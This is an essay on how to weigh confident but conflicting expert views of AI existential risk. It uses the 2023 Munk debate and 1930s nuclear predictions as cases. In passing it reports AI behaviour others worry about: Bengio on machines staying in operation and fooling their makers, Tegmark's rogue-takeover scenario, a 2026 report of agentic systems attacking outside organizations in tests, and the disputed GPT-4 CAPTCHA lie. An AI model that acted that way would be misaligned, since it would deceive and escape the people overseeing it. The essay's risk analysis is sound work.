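# Expert confidence about AI safety: incompatible reasons, past errors and ways to weigh conflicting views

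## What it means for experts to agree on safety but not on why

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or something on a similar scale. Many experts are confident that it won't, while others who are equally well qualified put the chance at ten per cent or far higher. Most of the people who have to act on the answer, from legislators to investors, cannot check the technical arguments, so they rely on expert opinion and take broad agreement among experts as a good sign. Philosophers and economists have studied for decades how much weight such agreement deserves, mostly in courts and committees.

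Agreement among experts is harder to interpret when they have incompatible reasons, meaning reasons for the same conclusion that cannot all be true. For example, two experts, A and B, might both call AI safe. A expects powerful AI (systems that outperform people at most intellectual work) and thinks its makers will be able to control it. B thinks no such AI is coming. A listener who only counts verdicts has two votes for safety, but A and B cannot both be right about where the technology is going. Even a listener with no expertise can tell that one of them has misjudged a central question.

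AI is safe if either expert A or expert B is right, so their conflicting reasons don't make the conclusion false. But it is no longer obvious that two experts agreeing supports the conclusion more than one expert's opinion would.

### Three things that people call inconsistency

The charge of inconsistency can mean several things, and only one of them is a fault in somebody's reasoning.

Experts may give different probabilities for the same event. A probability here is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a person is that a claim is true. In the broad sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), two people disagree whenever their confidence differs, even if both lean the same way. An expert who gives catastrophe a 2 per cent chance therefore disagrees with one who gives it 20 per cent, though both think it unlikely. Both may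 have reasoned well from different evidence.

Experts may also reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons, as A and B do. They can assign the same probability to catastrophe, so a list of their estimates would show no disagreement.

Finally, one person's answers may be inconsistent with each other. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, give the example of a committee on climate change. A member can consistently be certain of any two of these claims, but not all three: carbon dioxide has passed some threshold, passing it leads to ice-free Arctic summers, and Arctic summers are not ice-free. Less extreme probabilities can also conflict. Suppose someone gives powerful AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 50 per cent chance if it does. Their overall probability of catastrophe must then be at least 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). If they say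 5 per cent, their answers are inconsistent, whatever the truth about AI.

### When agreement counts as evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if you learn that people who judge a question at least as well as you do share your view and are more confident in it, you should probably become more confident too. How much more depends on how good their judgment is and where their views came from.

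Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, is one measure of a forecaster's skill. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. Nobody can check an expert's calibration on AI catastrophe directly, because the event would happen at most once, so any evidence has to come from the expert's forecasts on other questions.

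A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of similar past cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to their mathematics homework. When they have disagreed, Janice has been right 40 per cent of the time, Danny 40 per cent, and neither of them 20 per cent. Before anyone checks the next disputed problem, 40 per cent is a sensible starting estimate of each student's chance of being right. It is easy to forget that both can be wrong. In the AI case, if A is wrong about control and B is wrong about arrival, both are also wrong to conclude that AI is safe.

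Two pieces of evidence are independent when an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Suppose a listener has no idea whether a claim is true, and two witnesses, each right 80 per cent of the time, both confirm it. The listener should be about 94 per cent confident if the witnesses observed the matter separately, but only 80 per cent confident if one copied the other.

Separate pieces of evidence can simply be added together only when they don't conflict. This matters for A and B, whose views may seem independent because one has thought about control and the other about the limits of the technology. Suppose a man is accused of a burglary in London, and one witness places him in Paris that night while another places him in Rome. Each alibi would clear him, but each is also evidence against the other, so a jury would be right to trust these witnesses less than two who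 both saw him in Paris.

One person can have two arguments for safety without any such conflict. B might believe that powerful AI is not coming, and also that people could control it if it did come. The claim about control is a fallback argument, meaning one that still holds if another argument for safety fails. B can believe both because the claim about control does not imply that powerful AI will come. But B cannot adopt A's whole position, which includes the forecast that powerful AI will arrive.

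Some invented numbers show how much a fallback matters. Suppose A and B both think that a failure of control would mean catastrophe, and B gives powerful AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If B has a fallback, and thinks control would fail only 10 per cent of the time, B's estimate of the overall risk is 1 per cent. If B has no fallback, and thinks control would fail 90 per cent of the time, the estimate is 9 per cent. If A gives arrival a 90 per cent chance and failure of control a 10 per cent chance, A's estimate is also 9 per cent. A and a B without a fallback therefore report the same risk but disagree about both probabilities behind it.

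### Spurious unanimity

Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, credits the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin with the phrase "spurious unanimity" for a similar situation, in which parties agree on incompatible grounds, as when two countries both choose war because each is confident of winning.

Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe a government that proposes a toll bridge between an island and the mainland. The island is rich, unspoilt and thinly populated, but lacks public services. The mainland is poor, crowded and industrial, and lacks places for recreation. The Islanders expect most of the traffic to come from the island, and the Mainlanders expect most of it to come from the mainland. Each group wants the outcome it expects, so both support the bridge. Their disagreements about what will happen and what would be good cancel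 out. Mongin and Pivato call this "deep disagreement below a surface agreement", and conclude that such unanimity does not oblige the government to build.

Mongin was writing about preferences, and he was criticizing the Pareto principle, the rule that society should prefer one option to another if every member does. A preference for the bridge depends on both what a person believes about traffic and what they want it to be. A and B are not choosing anything and may want the same future, so applying Mongin's idea to their beliefs extends it. Dietrich and List set a precedent for this in the second part of their work, where they cite Mongin and allow that a consensus on a composite claim may be spurious if people do not agree on its basis.

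The extension is imperfect because one side of the water will be disappointed whichever way the traffic flows, whereas A and B's shared conclusion that AI is safe holds if either one's reason is right. The danger is that A is right that the AI will arrive and B, if B has no fallback, is right that it can't be controlled.

In a second example from Mongin and Pivato, which concerns beliefs more directly, Alice and Bob both assign probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent to three possibilities. Alice then learns privately that the third is false, and Bob learns privately that the first is false. Each now gives the middle possibility about 4 per cent, so their average is also about 4 per cent. Yet between them they have ruled out both alternatives, so the middle possibility is certain. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. A and B may not be in the same situation, but their matching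 figures can't rule it out, so someone has to ask them what they know.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed testing agreements of this sort by asking each person to keep his own values but evaluate the options with the other's probabilities. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* illustrates the test with two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Neither would fight if he used his opponent's estimate, so their agreement is not robust.

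A and B have no difference in values to hold fixed, so the nearest equivalent is to swap one answer at a time. If A keeps the 90 per cent chance of arrival but adopts B's view of control, A's risk of catastrophe rises from 9 to 81 per cent. If B adopts A's view of arrival, B's risk also rises from 9 to 81 per cent without a fallback, but only from 1 to 9 per cent with one. I expect few real experts are at either extreme, but the swap measures how much of a person's confidence depends on a single disputed answer.

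Averaging does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on what is averaged. The average of A's and B's verdicts is 9 per cent. Averaging their answers to each question separately gives 50 per cent for arrival and 50 per cent for failure of control, hence a risk of 25 per cent, far above what either of them believes. Averaging can also reverse a shared preference. In an example Metschl adapts from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, two people both prefer option y to option x, but averaging their probabilities and their valuations of the outcomes puts x ahead by 6 to 4.45. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that a listener who doubts the panel's overall competence can reasonably be gloomier than every expert on it, but that this is much less attractive if the panel knows its field.

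### The discursive dilemma

A third expert, C, thinks that powerful AI is coming and that nobody will be able to control it. In this version of the example, B has no fallback. All three accept that AI is dangerous if and only if powerful AI is coming and would be uncontrollable.

| Expert | Is powerful AI coming? | Would it be uncontrollable? | Is AI dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
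| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three experts accept each premise of the argument for danger, but two of the three reject its conclusion. The majority opinions are therefore inconsistent, even though each expert's own views are consistent. This kind of conflict is called a discursive dilemma. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager, who described it in 1986 as the "doctrinal paradox".

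In Nehring's own version, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which requires a duty of care, negligence, and harm caused by the negligence. Each judge denies a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore has a two-to-one majority, but all three judges conclude that the defendant owes nothing. The same could happen on an AI panel if one member denied that powerful AI was coming, another that it would have harmful aims, and a third that it could escape control. The panel would agree unanimously that AI is safe, even though a majority accepted each step of the argument that it isn't.

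Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each premise would remove the conflict here. Nehring proves that for many decisions that are more complicated, no voting rule can remove it unless one member decides alone. He thinks a unanimous verdict should bind a group whose members are looking after their own interests, but should carry much less weight when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. Experts who advise the public on AI seem closer to the judges, since the public needs their reasons as well as their votes.

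*Democracy and Argument* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004) compares having a panel vote on the premises with having it vote on the conclusion. The comparison uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Voting on the premises is clearly better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. If only the truth of the verdict matters, voting on the premises is still usually better, but in some cases voting on the conclusion is more reliable.

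Whether it is better to vote on the premises or on the conclusion can depend on whether the premises are true. Suppose three experts judge each premise independently, with a 60 per cent chance of being right each time. If both premises of the argument for danger are true, a vote on the premises detects the danger about 42 per cent of the time. A vote on the conclusion detects it only about 30 per cent of the time, because an expert who gets just one premise wrong votes "safe". If both premises are false, the vote on the conclusion is right about 93 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for the vote on the premises. Choosing a procedure therefore partly means choosing whether to risk missing a real danger or raising a false alarm. The panel must choose without knowing which error it faces, because knowing that would largely settle the question it is voting on.

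Another weakness of voting on premises is that someone has to choose the premises, and Dietrich and List concede that no purely formal criterion picks them out. Suppose the panel votes instead on whether at least one of the two worries (arrival and uncontrollability) is correct, and on whether the worries are either both correct or both mistaken. Together, these claims are logically equivalent to the original pair. All three experts accept the first claim, but A and B reject the second, so the panel now finds AI safe. These premises are artificial, and most people would prefer the original ones, but that preference comes from a judgment about the subject and not from logic.

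A writer on the forum page *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* defends voting on the conclusion in a contract case where two of three judges find no breach, for different reasons. To the writer, it seems wrong to vote on each premise separately and round each result off to true or false. The complaint is fair. If a listener treats the two-thirds majorities as probabilities, and the two questions as unrelated, the chance that both premises hold is four ninths, or 44 per cent, which is less than half, so the argument for danger no longer wins. But rounding 44 per cent down to "safe" would be at least as bad a mistake, and a vote on the conclusion does that kind of rounding too. Neither kind of vote records how sure the experts are, or what each would think if their main reason failed. B's vote for safety, as the table shows, depends entirely on powerful AI not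 arriving.

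## The Munk Debate of 2023: two speakers, two reasons why AI is not an existential threat

On 22 June 2023, four AI experts debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had both won the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, so comparing credentials could not settle the question.

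The moderator defined an existential threat as something that would end human civilization or set it back so far that it never recovered. The speakers still read the motion differently. *Munk Debate on AI*, a set of notes from an online forum, quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". Both claims would be true if the risk were one in a million.

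Before the speeches, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. The organizers' record, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), reports a 3-point swing against the motion and lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. Most of the audience evidently still saw AI as an existential threat, since a 3-point swing could not overturn that majority. A post by Munk Debates (2023) a few days later said that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, but many more could have done so in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. The voting system in the hall also reportedly broke down, and people voted by email afterwards, so the result is weak evidence about whose arguments were better.

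LeCun and Mitchell made quite different cases against the motion, but a vote against it did not show which of them had persuaded the voter. Each speaker gave an interview before the debate, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published all four.

### LeCun: engineers will make it safe

LeCun told The Hub that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines reliable. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, because the engine did not exist yet, and he thinks human-level AI is in the same position. He thinks people will have to build it on purpose, starting with systems much less intelligent than humans, which they can run in isolation and switch off, and improving them step by step.

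Separately, he argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, so engineers can make machines that are both clever and subservient. Baboons and chimpanzees compete for rank because evolution made them social animals with hierarchies, while orangutans, he said, have no desire to dominate anybody. If criminals or terrorists get powerful AI, he predicted, the "good people" will have stronger AI because they are more numerous and better funded. And if nobody can find a way to make the technology safe, people will abandon it, as they abandoned the nuclear-powered cars of the 1950s.

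Some of these arguments back each other up. If a machine did turn out to have unwanted motives, testing might reveal them while the machine was still weak, and if testing revealed a problem that nobody could fix, people could stop. But testing and stopping both require somebody to notice the danger in time. According to Video Highlight, Tegmark objected on stage that step-by-step refinement works for weaker technologies but may not work for something as powerful as superhuman AI. He had also told The Hub that commercial pressure had already overridden earlier advice, such as not to connect powerful systems to the internet or teach them to write code. If he is right about that pressure, stopping, which is LeCun's last resort, looks less dependable, because every company in the race would have to do it.

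Bengio's interview offers a reply to the argument about motives. He said a machine might try to stay in operation and control its surroundings without any urge to dominate, because both are useful for almost any goal its makers give it. It might also learn to please or fool them. The comparison with orangutans doesn't answer this, because it concerns evolved drives, while Bengio is worried about plans that a capable machine would work out for itself.

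LeCun's answer is a proposed design called "objective-driven AI". As Video Highlight describes it, a set of objectives and safety constraints controls what the system does, possibly with something like empathy built in. He acknowledged to The Hub that nobody had built it: "So we don't know if it works." Shortly afterwards he said that he had a solution and was therefore not worried, but an unbuilt design doesn't support that much confidence.

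Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who sides with the motion, writes in *Munk AI debate* that this design is probably the largest source of disagreement between him and LeCun. He expects it to produce human-level machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. He adds that LeCun's argument about good people having stronger AI would then fail too, because they would have no AI they could control to defend themselves.

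LeCun's confidence also depends on a forecast. When the interviewer asked which opposing argument he took most seriously, he replied that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are "intrinsically unsafe". He said they would still be unsafe if somebody reached human-level intelligence just by making them bigger. He didn't think that would happen, and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years (by mid-2028).

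His position has changed little since. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that by 2025 he thought human-level AI was achievable in five to ten years, probably through a different architecture, and still expected it to have built-in guardrails. According to Alliancy, he was still calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026. If LLMs do lead to human-level intelligence, his own view of them becomes a reason for alarm.

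### Mitchell: no such AI is in prospect

Mitchell told The Hub that current AI systems "have no agency of their own" and don't want anything. People see a mind in these systems because the systems use human language. But humans learn by acting on the world from infancy, and much of what they learn never gets written down, so she doubts that a system trained on text can have the same kind of knowledge.

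Mitchell's example was a widely reported story in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, supposedly hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs) and lied to the worker about why. The model could not access the web, and Mitchell concluded after looking into the episode that a person had guided it with prompts, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in.

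On stage she warned against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI" (quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*). According to Video Highlight, she pointed out that people in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted dangerous superintelligent machines. She also called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect yet lacks the common sense to understand what they mean by a request.

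Deliberate misuse was the only scenario she found plausible, and she doubted that even this could destroy humanity. Terrorists can already find out how to make weapons, and an attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology that protect society from sudden shocks. So she is not quite an Expert B without a fallback, because her arguments about common sense and resilience would both apply if powerful AI arrived. She developed them less than her doubts that it would arrive.

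The common-sense argument has a gap, which Byrnes explains by distinguishing knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, from knowledge of what one ought to do, such as that it's bad to murder a friend. An intelligent sociopath can have both kinds of knowledge and still not be moved by the second. Likewise, a machine might understand exactly what its makers wanted and do something else. Modern societies' record of resilience is only partly relevant, because the shocks they survived did not come from opponents more intelligent than people.

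Byrnes agrees with Mitchell that LLMs are a dead end but objects to her certainty. Other researchers are working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and learning through a body, and he thinks nobody should be 99 per cent sure that the whole field is more than thirty years from human-level AI. The motion also set no deadline. He says nobody would question the term "existential threat" if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123. Mitchell herself had told The Hub that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, so her case supports a narrower claim than the one the audience voted on.

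Mitchell returned to the gap between fluency and understanding in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a later public lecture at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They discussed her example of ChatGPT failing to draw a room without an elephant and then telling her that there was no elephant in the picture. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and could not see the picture. The example supports her complaint that conversation misleads people about the system behind it, but it is weak evidence about the next twenty years because engineers can connect the two programs.

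Her point about agency is also somewhat weaker now. Developers run systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and in 2026 some of these systems attacked outside organizations during tests, as "Autumn 2026: how an outsider can judge experts who disagree about AI" describes. Such systems can do damage whether or not they want anything in her sense, which remains an open question.

LeCun and Mitchell do agree on one premise, that LLMs alone won't reach human-level intelligence. A listener can give this agreement more weight than their shared verdict, because they reach that verdict for different reasons. Their arguments would also be weakened most if this premise were false. Mitchell would lose her main reason for confidence, and human-level AI could be the kind of system that LeCun himself calls unsafe.

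### Which reasons can stand together

Other experts are confident for a reason that neither speaker relied on much. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly. They say that even after a large advance in the laboratory, firms, professions and regulators would take decades to adopt it, as factories did with electricity, which would leave time to notice harms and respond. Their argument is most convincing where someone has to decide to use the technology, for example by letting AI run part of a hospital. It is less convincing for criminal gangs, which face fewer institutional barriers, and for an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, because the harm it did would not depend on anyone choosing to adopt it.

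The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI should be easy to control, partly because models trained on human writing learn human values early and in detail. Byrnes's sociopath is an obvious but not decisive objection, because Belrose and Pope also made a claim about how training shapes behaviour. People who share their view and people who share LeCun's can both be optimistic about control, but they disagree about whether today's kind of model is a good starting point.

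In 2024, Bengio published a review of the arguments against taking AI safety seriously. He answers different groups of sceptics separately, including those who think human-level AI is impossible or centuries away, those who expect it to be kind, and those who trust companies and existing laws to control it. This is helpful because an answer to one group is usually irrelevant to the next. His main reply is that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend. That is a good argument against complacency, but we cannot infer from it alone how likely catastrophe is. He had made a similar argument to The Hub, saying that he would worry even if superhuman AI were twenty years away, because societies take so long to act, as climate change has shown.

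The table below sorts pairs of reasons by whether one person could hold both. Some pairs are contradictory, and in others the second reason is a fallback for the first. The rest are merely compatible, meaning both reasons can be true but the second gives little protection if the first fails.

| First reason for confidence | Second reason for confidence | Relation | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI won't come in the foreseeable future (Mitchell) | Human-level AI will come within about ten years, with guardrails (LeCun, read as a firm forecast) | Contradictory | They give opposite answers about arrival. |
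| Human-level AI won't come in the foreseeable future (Mitchell) | If human-level AI comes, engineers can build in guardrails (LeCun, read as a conditional claim) | Fallback | The second reason involves no forecast about arrival. |
| Models trained on human text pick up human values and are easy to control (Belrose and Pope) | LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but safer systems will replace them (LeCun) | Contradictory | They disagree about whether the same models are safe. |
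| Text leaves out too much for LLMs to reach human level (Mitchell) | Models trained on human text pick up human values (Belrose and Pope) | Fallback | Text might convey values even if it can't convey experience of the physical world. |
| Human-level AI won't come in the foreseeable future (Mitchell) | Society will adopt AI slowly (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Fallback | An unexpected breakthrough would still take time to spread. |
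| Society will adopt AI slowly (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Engineers will correct mistakes by trial and error (LeCun) | Compatible | Correction needs time, and fast adoption would take that time away. |
| AI will have no drive to dominate (LeCun) | Engineers will correct mistakes by trial and error (LeCun) | Fallback | Tests could expose a bad motive, if the machine didn't hide it and the first failure wasn't fatal. |
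| Engineers can control powerful AI (LeCun) | Good people will have stronger AI than bad people (LeCun) | Compatible | The good people's advantage is useless if they can't control their own AI. |

LeCun and Mitchell contradicted each other less than their arguments on stage might suggest. On Byrnes's reading of the debate, LeCun thought human-level AI *might* come in five to twenty years, so he and Mitchell disagreed about how likely that was but did not flatly contradict each other. Mitchell could adopt LeCun's guardrails as a fallback, but she would first have to believe they would work, and Byrnes understood her to think that his research programme would not reach human-level AI at all.

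### Two experts and two averages

How much should a listener worry when two confident experts disagree about the steps in between? Some invented numbers help, though they are more extreme than anything LeCun or Mitchell said. Suppose that AI is certainly safe if progress stalls before it becomes powerful. Expert 1 gives stalling a 95 per cent chance, but thinks that if AI doesn't stall, the chance of safety is only 20 per cent. Expert 2 gives stalling a 5 per cent chance, and a 95 per cent chance of safety otherwise. Their overall probabilities of safety are:

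Expert 1: 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.20) = 96 per cent

Expert 2: 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.95) = 95.25 per cent

The average of these verdicts leaves a risk of about 4.4 per cent. A listener could instead average the answers to each question. The average chance that AI doesn't stall is 50 per cent, and the average chance of catastrophe in that case is 42.5 per cent (halfway between 80 and 5). Multiplying these gives a risk of 21.25 per cent, nearly five times as high. The same problem with averages appeared in the previous section, where spurious unanimity hid a disagreement about both premises. The difference between the two results doesn't show which average is better.

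One way to find out what each method assumes is to ask how safe the listener should feel if AI has not stalled. A listener who averaged the verdicts should say 91.25 per cent. Expert 1 had given this outcome a 5 per cent chance and Expert 2 had given it 95 per cent, so Expert 2 now looks far more credible. By the ordinary rules of probability, the listener should weight their opinions about control in the same proportions: (0.05 × 20) + (0.95 × 95) = 91.25. A listener who averages the verdicts therefore trusts each expert mainly about the future that expert considers likely. Expert 1's pessimism about control gets only 5 per cent of the weight if AI has not stalled, which is the only case where control matters.

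That is reasonable if both judgments depend on the same skill. An expert who was badly wrong about how far AI would advance may have misunderstood how the systems work, and could be wrong about control for the same reason. But it is unreasonable if the skills are separate. For example, Expert 1 might have spent a career studying how complex systems escape their operators' control, and picked up the forecast that AI would stall from colleagues.

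Averaging the premises assumes that the skills are entirely separate. It amounts to tossing one coin to decide whose forecast about stalling to believe and another to decide whose view of control to believe. There are four possible results. If both coins favour Expert 1, the risk is 4 per cent, and if both favour Expert 2, it is 4.75 per cent. Believing Expert 1 on stalling and Expert 2 on control gives 0.25 per cent. Believing Expert 2 on stalling and Expert 1 on control gives 76 per cent, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the averaged risk. Neither expert believes this last combination, but that is not a reason to ignore it, because it only requires each expert to be right about one question.

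Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the listener keeps the 50 per cent chance of stalling, and gives Expert 1's view of control a weight *w* if AI doesn't stall. The risk is then 2.5 per cent plus 37.5 per cent times *w*. Averaging verdicts sets *w* at 0.05, and averaging premises sets it at 0.5. A listener who thinks Expert 1 should lose a good deal of credibility for a failed forecast, but not nearly all of it, might choose 0.25, which gives a risk of about 12 per cent. No formula supplies *w*, so the listener has to find out where each expert's opinion about control came from.

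### When one person adds up the safe futures

A confident expert has a good reply to all this. Futures that exclude one another can each be safe, and there is nothing irrational about being confident because most of them are. Someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella can be sure of staying dry because it will either be sunny, or cloudy without rain, even though it can't be both. In the same way, one person might divide the future of AI as follows:

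| What happens | Chance of it happening | Chance of safety if it happens | Contribution to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Powerful AI arrives and spreads slowly | 30% | 97% | 29.1% |
| Powerful AI arrives fast and is easy to control | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI arrives fast and is hard to control | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 94.6% |

This person uses Mitchell's reason in the first row, Narayanan and Kapoor's in the second and LeCun's in the third, without contradicting themselves or anyone else. The reasoning is valid, but its strength depends on the probabilities, especially that of the last row, which contributes more than half of the remaining risk. If that probability were 25 per cent instead of 5, with the extra 20 points taken from stalling, the probability of safety would fall to 82.6 per cent. So the person needs to explain why they give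 a fast arrival with poor control only a 5 per cent chance.

One person has to defend every row of this table, including the rows they don't expect to need, so a group of experts can't supply it just by contributing one row each. Somebody might quote Expert 1 on stalling and Expert 2 on control, and conclude that AI is 99.75 per cent safe, a more confident claim than either expert makes. The arithmetic is right, but that person must explain why Expert 2 is wrong about stalling and Expert 1 is wrong about control. A pessimist could use the same experts' other two premises to conclude that there is a 76 per cent chance of catastrophe.

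By this standard, both opponents of the motion did better than a caricature of their views would suggest. According to Video Highlight, Mitchell gave separate reasons for dismissing a malevolent superintelligence, a well-meaning one that misunderstands its instructions, and a group of humans bent on destruction. LeCun gave separate answers about bad motives and bad actors. Both offered the least against the scenario in which LLMs keep improving until they become powerful and nobody has replaced them with anything safer.

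### The same test for people who expect catastrophe

Tegmark told The Hub that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A rogue system might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match human goals, much as people have driven other species extinct by clearing forests for money. Someone might order an obedient system to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that keep people in charge might lose out to those that hand decisions to AI, until people are neither in control nor economically useful.

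A takeover requires a machine that disobeys, while Tegmark's second scenario, misuse, requires one that obeys. The same machine can't do both at once, but one machine could disobey while another obeys, and Tegmark presents misuse as a danger that remains even if somebody solves the problem of obedience. Gradual loss of control is compatible with either scenario, because machines could do exactly what their owners ask while the owners, competing with one another, ask for more and more. The scenarios conflict only as forecasts of what comes first, since a sudden takeover would leave no time for a gradual loss of control.

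Two pessimists can nevertheless agree for incompatible reasons, and the same arithmetic applies to them as to the optimists. Suppose powerful AI is certain to arrive. Pessimist 1 thinks people will probably lose control of it (90 per cent), with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do and a 2 per cent chance if they don't. Pessimist 2 thinks loss of control is unlikely (10 per cent) and would bring only a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, but puts the risk from misuse at 50 per cent if control holds. Both totals are 45.2 per cent. Averaging their premises instead gives 26 per cent, because each pessimist thinks the other's route to catastrophe is very unlikely. Their agreement on 45 per cent is therefore no more reliable than the two optimists' agreement on about 4 per cent.

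Tegmark and Bengio, by contrast, each defended more than one route to catastrophe. Bengio told The Hub that people could misuse very powerful AI or lose control of it, and explained how each could happen. They also had the easier task, because one plausible route is enough to make AI a threat, while their opponents had to rule out every route. Anyone who claims that catastrophe is *likely* loses that advantage, because they must show that one route, or several combined, makes it probable. Three independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a combined chance of only about 14 per cent.

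Tegmark's three scenarios, as he described them, all depend on superhuman AI, whether it competes with people, goes rogue or kills on command. He argued that superhuman AI would do every job better than people "by definition", which is true but leaves open whether anyone will build it. Mitchell told The Hub that she saw no evidence of AI becoming capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of their lives. Someone who thinks superhuman AI has a 30 per cent chance of ever arriving cannot put the total risk from these three scenarios above 30 per cent, however persuasive each one is.

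## Nuclear physics, 1933 to 1954: confident dismissals and two safety calculations

In the 1930s several leading physicists doubted that anyone would ever get useful energy out of the atomic nucleus. By 1945 the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The doubters are now a standard example of confidently wrong experts, including in arguments about AI, though most of them had good reasons at the time. Physicists later made two predictions about the effects of their own bombs, only one of which was correct, and the other was badly wrong.

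### Rutherford and Einstein on bombarding atoms

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus in 1911, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his Cambridge laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), though each proton carried less than 1 MeV.

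The beam still uses more energy than it releases, because nearly every proton misses. A nucleus is tiny compared with its atom, and its positive charge repels the proton. With protons of 0.5 MeV, about one in 35 would have to split a nucleus to release as much energy as the beam carried, and the real figure was far below one in a million. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, points out that Rutherford was discussing beams of this kind, and he was right about them.

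Reports differ on how far into the future his claim extended. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire story, reports only that he said experiments had proved the hopes of releasing this energy to be "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that he limited the claim to present knowledge and "the means at present at our disposal". But according to a biography quoted in the notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), he said that physicists were not likely ever to control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value. His evidence supported a claim about existing methods but not the word "ever", because his own laboratory had discovered the neutron in 1932, and nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no charge.

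Albert Einstein gave a similar answer in December 1934, when he visited Pittsburgh to lecture on the equivalence of mass and energy. Newspapers were already discussing the subject (Topper and Vincent, 2007, *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence*), and reporters interviewed him before the lecture. In the usual version of his remark, he compared splitting atoms by bombardment to shooting birds in the dark in a place with few birds. His equation E = mc² gives the energy a nucleus would release by losing mass, but not a way to make it lose mass.

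Rutherford's beam wasted energy for the same reason, too few hits, so Einstein was repeating part of Rutherford's argument. Invention & Technology lists Niels Bohr, Robert Millikan and Isidor Rabi among the others who agreed. If all five relied on the same bombardment experiments, a listener in 1934 should have given their combined opinion little more weight than the opinion of one.

### Szilard's chain reaction and Fermi's ten per cent

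Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in the London newspapers. Soon afterwards, he realized that some element might emit two neutrons when it absorbed one. Those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings, the chain would have split roughly as many nuclei as there are in a kilogram of uranium.

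This idea avoids both objections. The reaction supplies its own projectiles, so it needs no beam. A neutron that misses one nucleus keeps going until it hits another or escapes, so in a large enough lump most neutrons will hit a nucleus.

But Szilard did not know of an element that behaved this way. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed heavy enough to break apart and release a neutron. It turned out to be stable, and Szilard blamed the mistake on a wrong published value for the mass of helium. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he couldn't interest other physicists. After experiments with indium also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent.

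That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons produced a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, which Frisch named fission. Szilard cancelled his withdrawal five weeks after sending it.

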